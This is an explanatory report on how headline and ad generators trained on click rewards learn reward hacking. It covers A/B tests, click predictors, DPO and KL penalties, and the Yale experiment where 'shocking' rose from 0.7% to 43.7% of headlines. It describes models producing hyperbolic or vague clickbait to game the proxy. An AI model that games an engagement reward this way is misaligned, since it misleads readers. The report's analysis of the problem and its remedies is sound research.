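# Reward hacking in text generators trained for clicks, and whether fidelity terms prevent it

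## Text generators that learn from audience response

A language model writes text by repeatedly picking the next word, or fragment of a word, according to probabilities it learned from earlier text. Developers can further adjust those probabilities so that the model writes more text that earns a high score. A score that comes from an audience, such as the number of clicks on a headline or an advertisement, is an engagement reward. Readers also rely on a headline to learn what the article reports, but clicks do not measure how well it informs them. A model can therefore raise its engagement reward by exaggerating or by leaving out the news. Marketing researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, in ways that do not serve the goal or that undermine it. One possible remedy is a fidelity term, a part of the training score that rewards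 agreement between a text and the source it describes.

Companies already train models on clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, which Meta trained on click records to rewrite advertisers' text. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, the group given AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7% higher (in relative terms, as from 3.0% to 3.2%) than the group given a model trained only to imitate good ads. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, calls training on test results the standard solution for marketing teams, because asking a general-purpose model for engaging text does not typically work.

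### A/B tests and click-through rates

An A/B test is a randomised comparison between versions of the same item. A publisher writes several headlines for one article, and software shows each visitor one of them at random, recording how often each headline appeared (its impressions) and how often somebody clicked. Because the assignment is random, a difference in clicks that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

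*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces one such test from Upworthy, an American publisher whose tests from 2013 to 2015 are public. Visitors saw a headline, sometimes with an image, and had to click to reach the article. This article was about fracking in New York, and each of its three headlines appeared about 2,700 times. A headline about New York's last chance to preserve its water supply drew 15 clicks, and one promising a way to help in under five minutes drew 19. The winner, with 34, described Yoko Ono as the only thing standing between New York and catastrophe. The click-through rates (CTR, clicks divided by impressions) were 0.56%, 0.72% and 1.24%. Chance could easily explain the gap between 15 and 19 clicks, but it would produce a gap as wide as that between 15 and 34 less than 1% of the time. Rates this low are normal, and the average across Upworthy's tests was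 1.52%.

Even for advertisers, CTR is often a proxy. They want purchases, as Jiang and colleagues note, but purchases are so rare that they make a much noisier training signal, so Meta used clicks.

A live test is also too slow for training, because the model writes many texts that no reader has seen. Developers instead use a click predictor, a second model trained on past audience data to estimate how a new text would do. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked an open model with 8 billion parameters which of two headlines for the same article readers would click. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After fine-tuning on click records from earlier tests, it was right on 86.5% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. The 86.5% somewhat overstates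 the fine-tuned model's accuracy, because Jung and An used the most clearly separated pair from each test. When the model had to pick the winner from all the headlines in a test, a little over four on average, it was right 46.1% of the time.

### Hyperbole and vagueness

In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, a local newspaper publishes an article whose only news is that city bus fares rise 5% in March. A model proposes three headlines.

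- Specific: "City bus fares to rise 5% in March"
- Hyperbolic: "Bus fares explode, leaving thousands stranded"
- Vague: "A change is coming that every bus rider should know about"

Fidelity is agreement between a text and its source. Informativeness is how much of the source's main content the text conveys. The specific headline has both. The hyperbolic headline lacks fidelity, since 5% is not an explosion and the article mentions no stranded passengers, but readers still learn that fares are going up. The vague headline has fidelity, since a change is coming and riders should know about it, but readers don't learn that the change concerns fares, how large it is, or when it starts.

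Hyperbolic wording overstates what the source says, and vague wording withholds it, often to make the reader curious. People call both clickbait, but the difference matters for any remedy because an editor can refute a hyperbolic headline by pointing to the article, whereas she can only object that a vague one is uninformative.

Researchers make a similar distinction between exaggerating and withholding information. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) list exaggeration separately from deliberately withholding essential facts and from using references too ambiguous to follow. The experiments in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* also test exaggerated and questioning headlines separately, comparing each with an accurate one. Actual headlines often combine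 exaggeration and withholding. When Aperstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to withhold the essential details of a story about the American debt limit, it kept the main detail in the headline and called the delay "shocking". Told to exaggerate a story about a North Carolina law, it wrote that readers would not believe the law's impact, without saying what the impact was.

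Their list also pairs each device with a legitimate use. A headline may disclose only part of a story while keeping its core claim, or stress an event in proportion to its importance. "Your bus ride costs 5% more from March" might well draw more clicks than the plain version without misleading anyone. So a rise in clicks doesn't by itself show that headlines have become misleading, and a model trained on an engagement reward could in principle earn its score with headlines like this one. Whether it does depends on which wordings the training favours.

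### From click records to a changed model

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the headline that won each A/B test. Given the article, the model learns to reproduce the winning headline, as training raises the probability of each successive word. With a click predictor, developers can also have the model write the candidates. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as rejection sampling, in which the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 texts for each prompt, a scoring model ranks them, and developers fine-tune only on the top ones. Training leaves out the losing texts, so the model never trains directly on what to avoid. Unless developers weight the examples, a headline that won by four clicks also counts as much as one that won by nineteen.

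*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a model on both preferred and rejected text. For headlines, each training example is an article with two headlines, one of which drew more clicks. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. For each headline, the method measures how much the model in training has raised its probability relative to the reference model. It then adjusts the model to widen the gap between the winning and losing headlines, giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Developers don't need a separate click predictor, because the method trains directly on pairs from the test results.

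DPO rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts. Suppose the vague bus headline beat the specific one. Training can widen the gap by making the vague headline more likely, but also by making both less likely, as long as the specific one's probability falls further. Lambert reports that both probabilities tend to fall in practice. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to texts that appear in no training pair.

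Reinforcement learning trains a model on texts that the model itself writes. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), and a scorer rates each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average rating from each rating and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of the words in above-average answers and lowers it for those in below-average answers.

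Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes a group of four headlines for the bus article. The click predictor gives the specific headline a CTR of 0.8%, two paraphrases of it 1.0% each, and the vague headline 1.6%. The average is 1.1% and the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so the vague headline gets a training signal of +1.67, the paraphrases −0.33 each, and the specific headline −1. The model becomes less likely to write the specific headline only because it scored lower than the others, even though nothing is wrong with it, and in the next round the model writes more headlines like the vague one.

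AdLlama's developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO that trains an additional network to estimate a text's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. The two methods behave alike for this report's purposes, and both differ more from DPO. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of headlines, in this case ones that editors wrote and readers saw. Under PPO or GRPO, the model learns from its own output, so it can produce wordings that no editor tested, where the least data supports the click predictor's estimates. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better than DPO in comparisons, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simpler.

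### The reference model and the KL penalty

A model trained to maximise a score without restraint can stop producing usable text. Lambert mentions repeated passages, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. To prevent this, developers compare the model in training with the reference model and penalise it for the difference. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every text and grows as those probabilities move apart. They multiply the divergence by a chosen weight, β, and subtract the result, called the KL penalty, from the reward. β therefore sets how strongly movement away from the reference model is penalised (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Most systems that learn from human judgements of quality still use such a penalty in 2026, according to Lambert,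 and DPO has the same β in its formula.

The penalty for a single headline depends on how much more often the trained model writes it than the reference model does. If the reference model would produce the vague bus headline once in a thousand attempts and the trained model produces it once in ten, the headline has become a hundred times as likely. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is about 4.6 times β. With β at 0.1, the vague headline needs about 0.46 more points of reward to offset the penalty. A headline whose probability has not changed has no penalty.

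Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including a fidelity term. It keeps the generator's output close to the texts the scoring model learned from, since the scoring model is accurate only on similar texts. It also preserves variety, since without it the generator may settle on a single high-scoring answer.

Neither reason concerns whether a headline is true. Rafailov and colleagues show that if training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each text would be its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, the penalty's weight, with the probabilities then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the reference model finds a specific headline and a vague one equally likely, and the vague one scores half a point higher. With β at 0.1, the optimal model writes the vague headline about 148 times as often as the specific one. With β at 1, it does so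 about 1.6 times as often. A heavier penalty shrinks the vague headline's advantage, but no value of β reverses it. Real training only approximates this optimum, though there is no reason to expect the approximation to favour accuracy.

*From What Works to Why It Works* describes fine-tuning a model with headline tests, during which the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The paper points out that β limits how far a model moves but not in which direction, so something else has to limit the direction. Developers can add other penalties. Jiang and colleagues found that their model tended to write ads that were too long, so they added a length penalty alongside the KL penalty. They added no penalty for straying from the facts about the product. Under Meta's arrangement, that check fell to the advertisers, who could pick, edit or ignore the suggestions.

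A fidelity term would penalise untrue headlines during training. The model would learn from a composite objective, which combines an engagement reward with one or more other terms, and an untrue headline would raise the total reward only if its extra clicks outweighed the penalty. This might stop the model from writing the hyperbolic headline that bus fares explode, but not the vague one that a change is coming. The article contradicts the hyperbolic headline, so a fidelity term can penalise it, whereas the vague headline makes hardly any claim that the article could contradict.

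## What a click reward measures and what it misses

Ye and colleagues point out that visitors in Upworthy's tests could reach an article only by clicking, so its content had no effect on whether they clicked. Suppose two newspapers run the headline "Bus fares explode, leaving thousands stranded", one above an article about a 5% rise and the other above an article about fares that tripled overnight. If the two papers have similar readers, the headlines will draw clicks at the same rate, and an engagement reward computed from clicks will be the same for the false headline as for the true one.

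Readers use what they already know to judge how believable a headline looks, but a false headline can look believable. Someone who takes the bus every day may find a headline about exploding fares implausible and scroll on, and someone the newspaper misled last week may ignore it. An honest editor also stays within what the article supports, even when that is dull, while a model trained only on clicks has no such limit unless its developers add one.

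Clicks also miss some of the readers a headline serves best. Someone who reads "City bus fares to rise 5% in March" may learn all she wanted to know and not click. Click records don't distinguish her from someone who found the headline dull. If the headline were vague, she would have to click to get the news.

### Signals that arrive after the click

Publishers can also record what readers do after clicking. A reader who expected stranded passengers and finds a modest fare rise may leave within seconds, which shortens the recorded reading time. If this happens often, she may stop coming back. Publishers can also ask her in a survey whether the article matched its headline.

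These measures can detect a mismatch, but mostly among people who clicked. At Upworthy's average click-through rate of 1.52%, about 985 of every 1,000 impressions ended without a click. A person who believes the hyperbolic bus headline and scrolls on never learns that the article contradicts it, so she has no reason to complain or stay away. Reading time might even reward vagueness, since a reader who doesn't know that the change concerns fares must read further to find out. Return visits accumulate slowly, and a lost reader is hard to trace to one headline among the dozens she has seen.

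Distrust of this kind tends to extend to a whole outlet. AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) describes an Australian study in which 55 adults submitted 1,564 pieces of online content and marked 322 of them as false, misleading or untrustworthy. The sources they identified most often included mainstream outlets with clickbait-style headlines. Press Gazette's *clickbait has become self perpetuating cycle drowning out genuine news* also mentions a German study suggesting that typical clickbait phrases may raise click-through rates without leading to further engagement, but this evidence is second-hand and tentative.

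Training on a delayed signal also requires a way to predict it for texts that nobody has read yet. Jung and An tried this with watch time on short videos. After training on viewing records, their 8-billion-parameter model ranked videos correctly from the text alone 56.2% of the time, not far above chance. Watch time presumably depends more on the video than on its title. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts satisfaction with an article would need the article as input as well as the headline.

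Comments and shares are worse measures of satisfaction than clicks, though they seem more considered. People often comment because a post has angered them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* covers a study of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said that X's ranking algorithm gave replies far more weight than likes, although replies made up under 7% of interactions. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had caused people to see more of the content that provoked them, and that the company had since changed the weighting to favour friends' posts. People can also share an article without reading it. According to research cited in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, people share 75% of news links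 on social media without clicking on them first.

### The Upworthy archive

Sudhir, Ye and colleagues, and Jung and An all use the Upworthy Research Archive, a public dataset of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. It contains 150,817 versions of headlines and images, with 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median test had 14,342 impressions and 201 clicks. Some tests compared images, which cannot be recovered from the archive. Ye and colleagues removed those tests, leaving 17,681 tests with 77,245 headlines.

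Jung and An discard every test in the archive created between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, following a correction that the archive's curators published in 2024. The randomisation was unbalanced during that period, so a headline may have won because of who saw it.

Even a sound test can give only weak evidence of which headline attracts more clicks. Sudhir gives the example of two headlines for one article about the death penalty. One put the price of a legal execution at $3 million, and it drew 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions, or 0.63%. The other said that the execution of innocent people was reason enough to end the death penalty, then asked "But this?" It drew 26 clicks from 2,974 impressions, or 0.87%. Sudhir attributes the 38% difference to framing, since the article was the same. But if the two headlines were equally attractive, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about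 27% of the time. A developer who turned this test into a training pair would teach the model to withhold the point of the story based on a difference of seven clicks.

Weak evidence of this sort is common in the archive. Headlines there average 3,569 impressions each. With that many impressions, two headlines' click-through rates must differ by nearly 0.6 percentage points, more than a third of the average rate, to pass the usual significance test. Jung and An therefore kept only pairs whose rates differed significantly. They trained on 4,928 pairs from before October 2014 and tested on 2,892 later ones. About a third of the later experiments had no qualifying pair.

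### How developers build a click predictor

The simplest click predictors turn a headline into a list of numbers and fit a formula that relates those numbers to clicks. The numbers may be counts of words and word pairs, or an embedding, which is a language model's representation of the whole headline's meaning. Fine-tuning the language model itself to predict clicks gives a stronger predictor.

Some articles draw more clicks than others under any headline, so a good predictor has to separate the appeal of the article from the appeal of the wording. In one of Jung and An's models, the language model gives each headline a score, s, and each article has its own appeal term, a, so that a popular story doesn't raise its headlines' scores. The predicted click-through rate is σ(a + s), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a is −4.6, a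 headline with a score of 0 has a predicted rate of 1.0%, and one with a score of 0.5 has a rate of 1.6%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predicted rates to the recorded clicks, giving more weight to headlines with more impressions.

In another version, Jung and An gave the model all the headlines from one test and trained it to predict each headline's share of the clicks. The two versions performed about equally well, and both did much better than models they prompted for a prediction without training them for the task.

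| Predictor | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, asked without training | 53.7% |
| Regression on words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked without training | 72.1% |
| Regression on headline embeddings | about 75% |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict click-through rates | 82.7% |
| 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on click counts | 83.2% |
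| 8-billion-parameter model trained on click shares | 86.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on click counts | 87.4% |

Training on clicks mattered more than model size, since the smallest trained model beat a leading commercial one. Better prompting helped little. When Jung and An gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the ten most similar training pairs and their results, it still ranked only 71.2% of the test pairs correctly.

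Part of the gap comes from misjudging question headlines. When only one of two headlines had a question mark, that headline tended to lose, with a correlation of −0.174 between having the question mark and winning. The 8-billion-parameter model tended to choose the question headline, whether Jung and An asked which headline it would click or which had the higher click-through rate. Opus 5.5 tended to choose the headline without the question mark, but the effect was less than half its actual size. A developer who uses an untrained model as a stand-in for readers may therefore reward question headlines that readers pass over.

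Picking the best of several headlines remains hard. In 2024, Ye and colleagues found the winner 46.86% of the time with a fine-tuned model and about 38% of the time by prompting GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, without fine-tuning. Jung and An's best figure in November 2026 was 47.0%. The two best results are not strictly comparable, because Ye and colleagues split the headline tests into training and evaluation sets at random, while Jung and An split them by date. Noise probably accounts for some of the remaining errors. When headlines are close, the one with the most recorded clicks is often not the one readers would prefer over a longer test, so no predictor could reliably pick the recorded winner.

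The fine-tuned predictors in the table all score a headline alone or alongside competing headlines, without taking the article as input. Even if readers could sense a false headline before clicking, these predictors would have no article text to check it against. A generator trained against one of them would get the same score for the exploding-fares headline whether the article reported a 5% rise or a crisis.

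### What models learn from ordinary click logs

Many companies have few randomised tests but years of records showing how each published text performed. These records mix the effect of the wording with everything else that affected the audience. Because of this confounding, a model cannot learn from the records alone which words caused the result.

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, gives the example of a rental site where listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings. The low prices attract the bookings, and owners of cheap listings tend to call them affordable. A model trained on the site's booking records may learn that the word itself brings bookings and put it in the title of a luxury property.

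Loghmani then produced the effect deliberately, using answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Answers posted on Mondays had higher scores than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people visited the site early in the week. He added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, though the greeting had no bearing on an answer's quality, and trained a model with DPO to prefer higher-scoring answers. Before training, the model used the word "Happy" in 1.1% of its answers. A model trained only to imitate the altered data used it in 13.7%, close to the one in seven expected from Mondays alone. The DPO model exaggerated the pattern, using the word in 21.2% of its answers.

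To estimate how much confounding reduces a headline model's accuracy, Loghmani kept only one randomly chosen version from each Upworthy test, which left records like those of a publisher that never runs tests. He scored models by AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the full tests scored 0.82, and one trained on the single versions scored 0.74. The second model also had only about 26% as many headlines to learn from, so confounding may explain only part of the difference.

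Loghmani's method corrects for a confounder only if developers have measured it. The method estimates how much the confounder contributed to each result and subtracts that amount before training. In a simulation, he rewarded sports headlines for positive sentiment and added a bonus for those about popular East Coast teams. A model trained on the raw reward named such teams in about 1,190 of 3,000 headlines, up from 696 before training. A model trained with the correction named them in about 531, and its headlines were also more positive.

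Randomised tests avoid most of this trouble, but they don't solve the timing problem. They can correctly show that wording a headline as "Bus fares explode" gets more clicks than wording it plainly, even though the first wording is false.

### Whether hyperbole and vagueness draw more clicks

Ottaviani and colleagues distinguish two meanings of clickbait: whatever attracts the most clicks, and a sensational style, which may or may not attract them. Training on clicks rewards the first, so it produces a sensational style only if that style gets more clicks in the training data.

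The randomised evidence is mixed. Question marks, a common way of withholding information, reduce clicks. Numbers usually make a headline more specific, and Jung and An cite a 2026 analysis by Peters and colleagues in which numerals raised click-through in the Upworthy tests by 5.2% after statistical controls. Neither finding suggests that readers always reward vagueness. But question marks and numbers are imperfect measures of how much a headline tells the reader, because a question can be informative and a number can introduce a list whose contents remain hidden.

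Individual tests can show the opposite. Jung and An describe two headlines for one article. One said that Batman had post-traumatic stress disorder, and its click-through rate was 0.27%. The vaguer one said only that a superhero had a mental illness, and its rate was 1.20%, more than four times as high. But the losing headline also ended in a question, and Jung and An chose the pair partly for that reason, so the test cannot show which difference mattered. The winning Yoko Ono headline about fracking is limited as evidence for hyperbole in a similar way, because it introduced a celebrity as well as a catastrophe.

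Curiosity may not explain the appeal of clickbait either. In one study, Molina and co-authors compared headlines that automatic detectors had classed as clickbait with other headlines. In a second, they varied the headline of a single news story so that each version had only one clickbait feature. Clickbait did not arouse more curiosity in either study. They also found that four detectors agreed only 47% of the time on whether a headline was clickbait, so two studies of clickbait may be measuring quite different headlines.

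Studies of real social media posts more often find an advantage for some kinds of clickbait. Jung, Stieglitz and colleagues (2022), in *Click Me…! The Influence of Clickbait on User Engagement in Social Media*, examined more than 4,400 Facebook posts from ten news sources and found more interaction with posts that used clickbait phrases or unusual punctuation. The type of clickbait seems to matter. In an analysis described in Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That’s the Point*, people were nearly three times as likely to share posts designed to provoke anger as posts without clickbait, but posts that withheld information got fewer likes, shares and comments. However, these studies count public reactions, and they have the same confounding problem as a company's logs, since an angry post about vaccines may spread because of its tone or its topic.

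Overall, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that hyperbole and vagueness win clicks, but the training problem can arise without one. A small advantage for certain words in one publisher's records may be enough, because training can amplify it, as the "Happy Monday!" experiment shows. The jump in "shocking" after training on headline tests is consistent with that.

### Stated intentions and real clicks

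An experiment published in PLOS One in November 2026 appears to show that clickbait drives readers away. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar describes how 203 adults each rated a mix of true and false mock social media posts, with both kinds appearing in clickbait and non-clickbait styles. Cooperativa reports in *Investigación concluyó que el "clickbait" ahuyenta las visitas y socava la confianza* (2026) that the participants were British social media users aged 18 to 35, 70% of them university-educated, and that the posts dealt with subjects such as climate change, vaccines and AI.

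Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, and even less likely if the post was clickbait. They also found clickbait posts less truthful and less credible. The style damaged true posts more than false ones. Cooperativa quotes a Northumbria University press statement in which Michael Craig, one of the researchers, explained that readers are already sceptical of false posts, so those posts have little trust to lose, whereas readers start out trusting true ones.

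These results are evidence about credibility, but they are weak evidence of which headline would win an A/B test, because the experiment did not measure clicks. Liking or sharing a post tells other people something about the person who does it, whereas a click is private and takes a few seconds. Someone might click on a headline about exploding bus fares because she doubts it, and not want to share it.

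Asking people also changes how they behave. A survey participant looks at every post and considers her answer, perhaps thinking about how it makes her look. On a phone she scrolls past most posts without noticing them, so a word that catches her eye can raise clicks even if she would dislike it on reflection. An earlier study from the University of Texas at Austin has the same limitation. It found that political outrage did not increase the engagement people intended, according to The Irish Times' *Study finds clickbait content not so click-worthy*.

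An average rating and a click-through rate can also move in opposite directions, even when nobody's clicks contradict their ratings. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a plain bus headline and 10 click. A sensational version annoys nearly everyone who sees it, but 16 click. The average rating falls while the click-through rate rises by 60%, because the rating reflects all 1,000 people and the clicks come from a small minority. The PLOS One experiment gives some evidence that such minorities exist. The drop in intended engagement was concentrated among participants who knew more about how news media work, and those who knew less were more likely to find clickbait credible. Because the sample included so many graduates, the average drop may well be larger than it would be among the public.

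## How training on clicks produces hyperbolic headlines

Training turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, so a word that wins only slightly more clicks can become common in a model's headlines. In an experiment at Yale, the share of headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, and a click advantage of less than 6% could be enough to explain that rise.

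### From a reward difference to a probability

Under a KL penalty, each headline has a net value, which is its reward minus its share of the penalty. If one headline has a higher net value than another, the model can do better by shifting a little probability towards it. The shift increases the penalty on that headline and reduces it on the other. At the optimum, all headlines have the same net value, and no further shift helps. Solving for the probabilities gives the optimum that Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO, written here as a formula:

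π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here y is a headline for a given article, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, π(y) is its probability after training, and r(y) is its reward. Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result and describes it as exponentially tilting the original model by the reward.

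Because the reward is in an exponent, adding to it multiplies a headline's odds relative to other headlines. When β is 0.1, each additional 0.1 of reward multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

DPO leads to the same formula without a separate reward score. It assumes that the chance of one headline beating another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give each headline a 50% chance, and an advantage of 0.47 gives the higher-reward headline a 61.5% chance. DPO uses β times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) as the reward, and adjusts the model until these rewards fit the recorded wins and losses. If a word appears somewhat more often in winning headlines than in losing ones, the fitted reward for using it is slightly higher, and the model's probability of using it can be much higher.

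### The arithmetic of "shocking"

Running the formula backwards gives the reward advantage that would explain the Yale result. The share of headlines with the word rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, so the odds rose about 110-fold, from about 0.007 (0.7/99.3) to about 0.776 (43.7/56.3). The natural logarithm of 110 is 4.7, so at the optimum, the reward advantage for headlines with the word would have to be 4.7 times β. With β at 0.1, that is 0.47.

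The table applies the same calculation to other advantages, always starting from 0.7% with β at 0.1.

| Reward advantage of the word | Share of head-to-head tests it wins | Share of headlines containing it after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 12.4% |
| 0.47 | 61.5% | 43.7% |
| 0.6 | 64.6% | 74.0% |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 99.4% |

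A word that loses nearly 40% of its tests can therefore end up in almost half of all headlines, because the model maximises a score rather than matching the word's win rate. Only the penalty keeps it from using the best-scoring wording every time.

This arithmetic assumes that every headline with "shocking" has the same reward and every headline without it has the same lower reward. Real rewards also depend on the article and the rest of the wording. Because the formula is exponential, the highest-reward headlines in each group count for much more than the average ones. A few very successful uses of "shocking" could therefore produce a large rise in the word's use even if its average advantage were small.

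The result also depends heavily on β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, but 0.5 for summarising forum posts. At 0.5, a reward advantage of 0.47 would raise "shocking" only from 0.7% to 1.8%, and reaching 43.7% would require the word to win 91% of its tests. The calculation therefore shows how much amplification is possible, but it does not reconstruct the Yale experiment's settings.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a developer uses the predicted click-through rate itself as the reward, and a hyperbolic headline raises it from 1.0% to 1.6%. The difference is 0.006, and with β at 0.1 the headline becomes only 6% more likely relative to the plain one. If the developer instead uses the logarithm of the odds of a click, the difference is about 0.48, and the headline becomes about 117 times as likely, even though readers behave the same way in both cases.

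### How few clicks it takes

An average headline in the Upworthy archive drew about 54 clicks. Suppose two such headlines are equally attractive except that one contains "shocking". The difference between their click counts would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 clicks. If the word added three clicks on average, an improvement of less than 6%, the headline containing it would win about 61.5% of the tests. In the table, a word with that win rate ends up in 43.7% of headlines.

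Real headlines for one article differ in many ways, which blurs the effect of any one word, so the actual advantage would have to be larger. However, reasonable efforts to remove noise from the data may strengthen the model's preference for the word. If developers keep only tests with a statistically significant winner, they discard mostly near-ties, and in this simplified case the word wins about 80% of the tests that remain.

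The reward also stays the same however often the model repeats itself. The tests measured how readers responded to a word among the headlines they were seeing at the time, presumably without "shocking" in nearly every second one. Readers who see the word that often may stop noticing it. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* claims that this kind of engagement rises briefly before readers learn to distrust the pattern. The article gives no data for this, but a score computed for one headline at a time cannot reflect the harm from repetition across a site.

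### Feedback during training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which studies image generators, describes a feedback loop in which a model that shifts slightly towards high-scoring outputs produces more of them, so the next round of training includes more of them too. The KL penalty applies only to outputs that the model generates. If a headline model has nearly stopped writing "City bus fares to rise 5% in March", that headline seldom appears in a training group, and the model has few chances to learn that it was acceptable. DPO on a fixed set of headlines doesn't have this loop, unless developers keep adding new pairs that the model wrote.

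Variety tends to fall along with accuracy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that for any fixed β, a large enough gap between the best strategy and the next best puts almost all of the probability on the best one. Variety may fall even without much of a gap, since *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained models often settle on a few solutions when others would earn equal or nearly equal rewards.

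A model can learn to exaggerate without being rewarded for exaggeration itself. Aperstein and colleagues describe clickbait as otherwise legitimate ways of engaging readers, amplified out of proportion. An editor might reasonably use "shocking" for one story in 150, but a model that uses it for two stories in five must be applying it to many that are not shocking.

### The Yale headline experiment

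Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) studied this amplification in *Why it Works*, using headlines from the Upworthy archive. A later abstract of the study, *From What Works to Why It Works*, gives the dataset size as 23,437 tested headlines. The archive doesn't include the articles, so the team collected their texts from the web, according to Sudhir's slides. They then fine-tuned a language model with ordinary DPO, using the test results to decide which headline in each pair the model should prefer.

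*Clickbait?* (2019) deliberately trained a system to write sensational headlines. Wang and colleagues' version of DPO used only wins and losses, but the trained model still became more sensational. Besides the jump in "shocking", the abstract reports that training amplified hyperbolic language independently of that word and narrowed the model's vocabulary. Sudhir's slides report a 10- to 25-fold increase in clickbait phrases. The model overused its five most frequent words and almost stopped using words outside the 500 most common.

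These results could have two causes. "Shocking" may really have drawn more clicks, in which case the model learned a fact about Upworthy's readers and applied it far too widely. Or the word may have happened to appear in headlines that won for other reasons, such as a surprising story. In *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, Sudhir leans towards the second explanation. He warns that training on outcomes alone risks overfitting (learning accidents of the training data) and contrasts lasting principles with surface correlations.

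More tests would correct an accidental association between the word and clicks, because the word would stop winning as the data grew. But if the word does attract more clicks, further tests would not remove the model's preference for it and might teach that preference more reliably. The reported figures don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

### Training with explanations

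To remedy this, Wang and colleagues give the model explanations of why headlines succeed, along with the results. They call the set of explanations a knowledge block, or K. The explanations cover techniques such as curiosity gaps (leaving a question open so that the reader wants the answer), building the headline around a protagonist, and including specific details that matter to the audience.

1. A language model with strong reasoning ability looks at a small batch of headline pairs. It knows which headline won each test and proposes reasons for the wins.
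2. The researchers test each proposed hypothesis across the full training data by measuring whether it improves the headlines that a model generates.
3. A search through combinations of the surviving hypotheses finds the set that works best together, since two good hypotheses may overlap or conflict.
4. The researchers fine-tune the headline model with that set, K, included in its input alongside the article.

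Validation matters because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any result. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, give an example from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier automated methods had produced the hypothesis that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" identifies Republican speakers. The phrase is actually associated with whichever party holds the majority, and the pattern reverses in other sessions. Data scientists judged 20–25% of the hypotheses from earlier methods to be false discoveries, compared with under 5% for Sengupta and colleagues' system, which runs statistical tests that control for other factors.

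Wang and colleagues validate a hypothesis by testing whether using it leads to better headlines by the study's measures. Passing this test does not prove that the hypothesis correctly explains why readers clicked, though it may be good enough for writing headlines. But if a misleading technique scores well on those measures, a hypothesis based on it can pass too.

According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, K constrains direction, which β does not. In the tilting formula, adding K to the input changes the reference model's starting probabilities. Suppose K makes "shocking" ten times rarer, at 0.07% of headlines. The same 110-fold rise in odds would then take it to about 7%, rather than 43.7%. But at the exact optimum, K does not cancel any reward advantage that remains after the model has taken the explanations into account.

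In practice, training never reaches that optimum, and the model has to generalise from a limited number of tests. When a headline about a named person with a surprising problem wins, a model without K may learn to repeat the headline's most striking word. A model given K as input may instead attribute the win to the protagonist. This would explain why K helped most when training data was scarce. Sudhir reports that the method achieved much higher engagement scores with just 25% of the tests.

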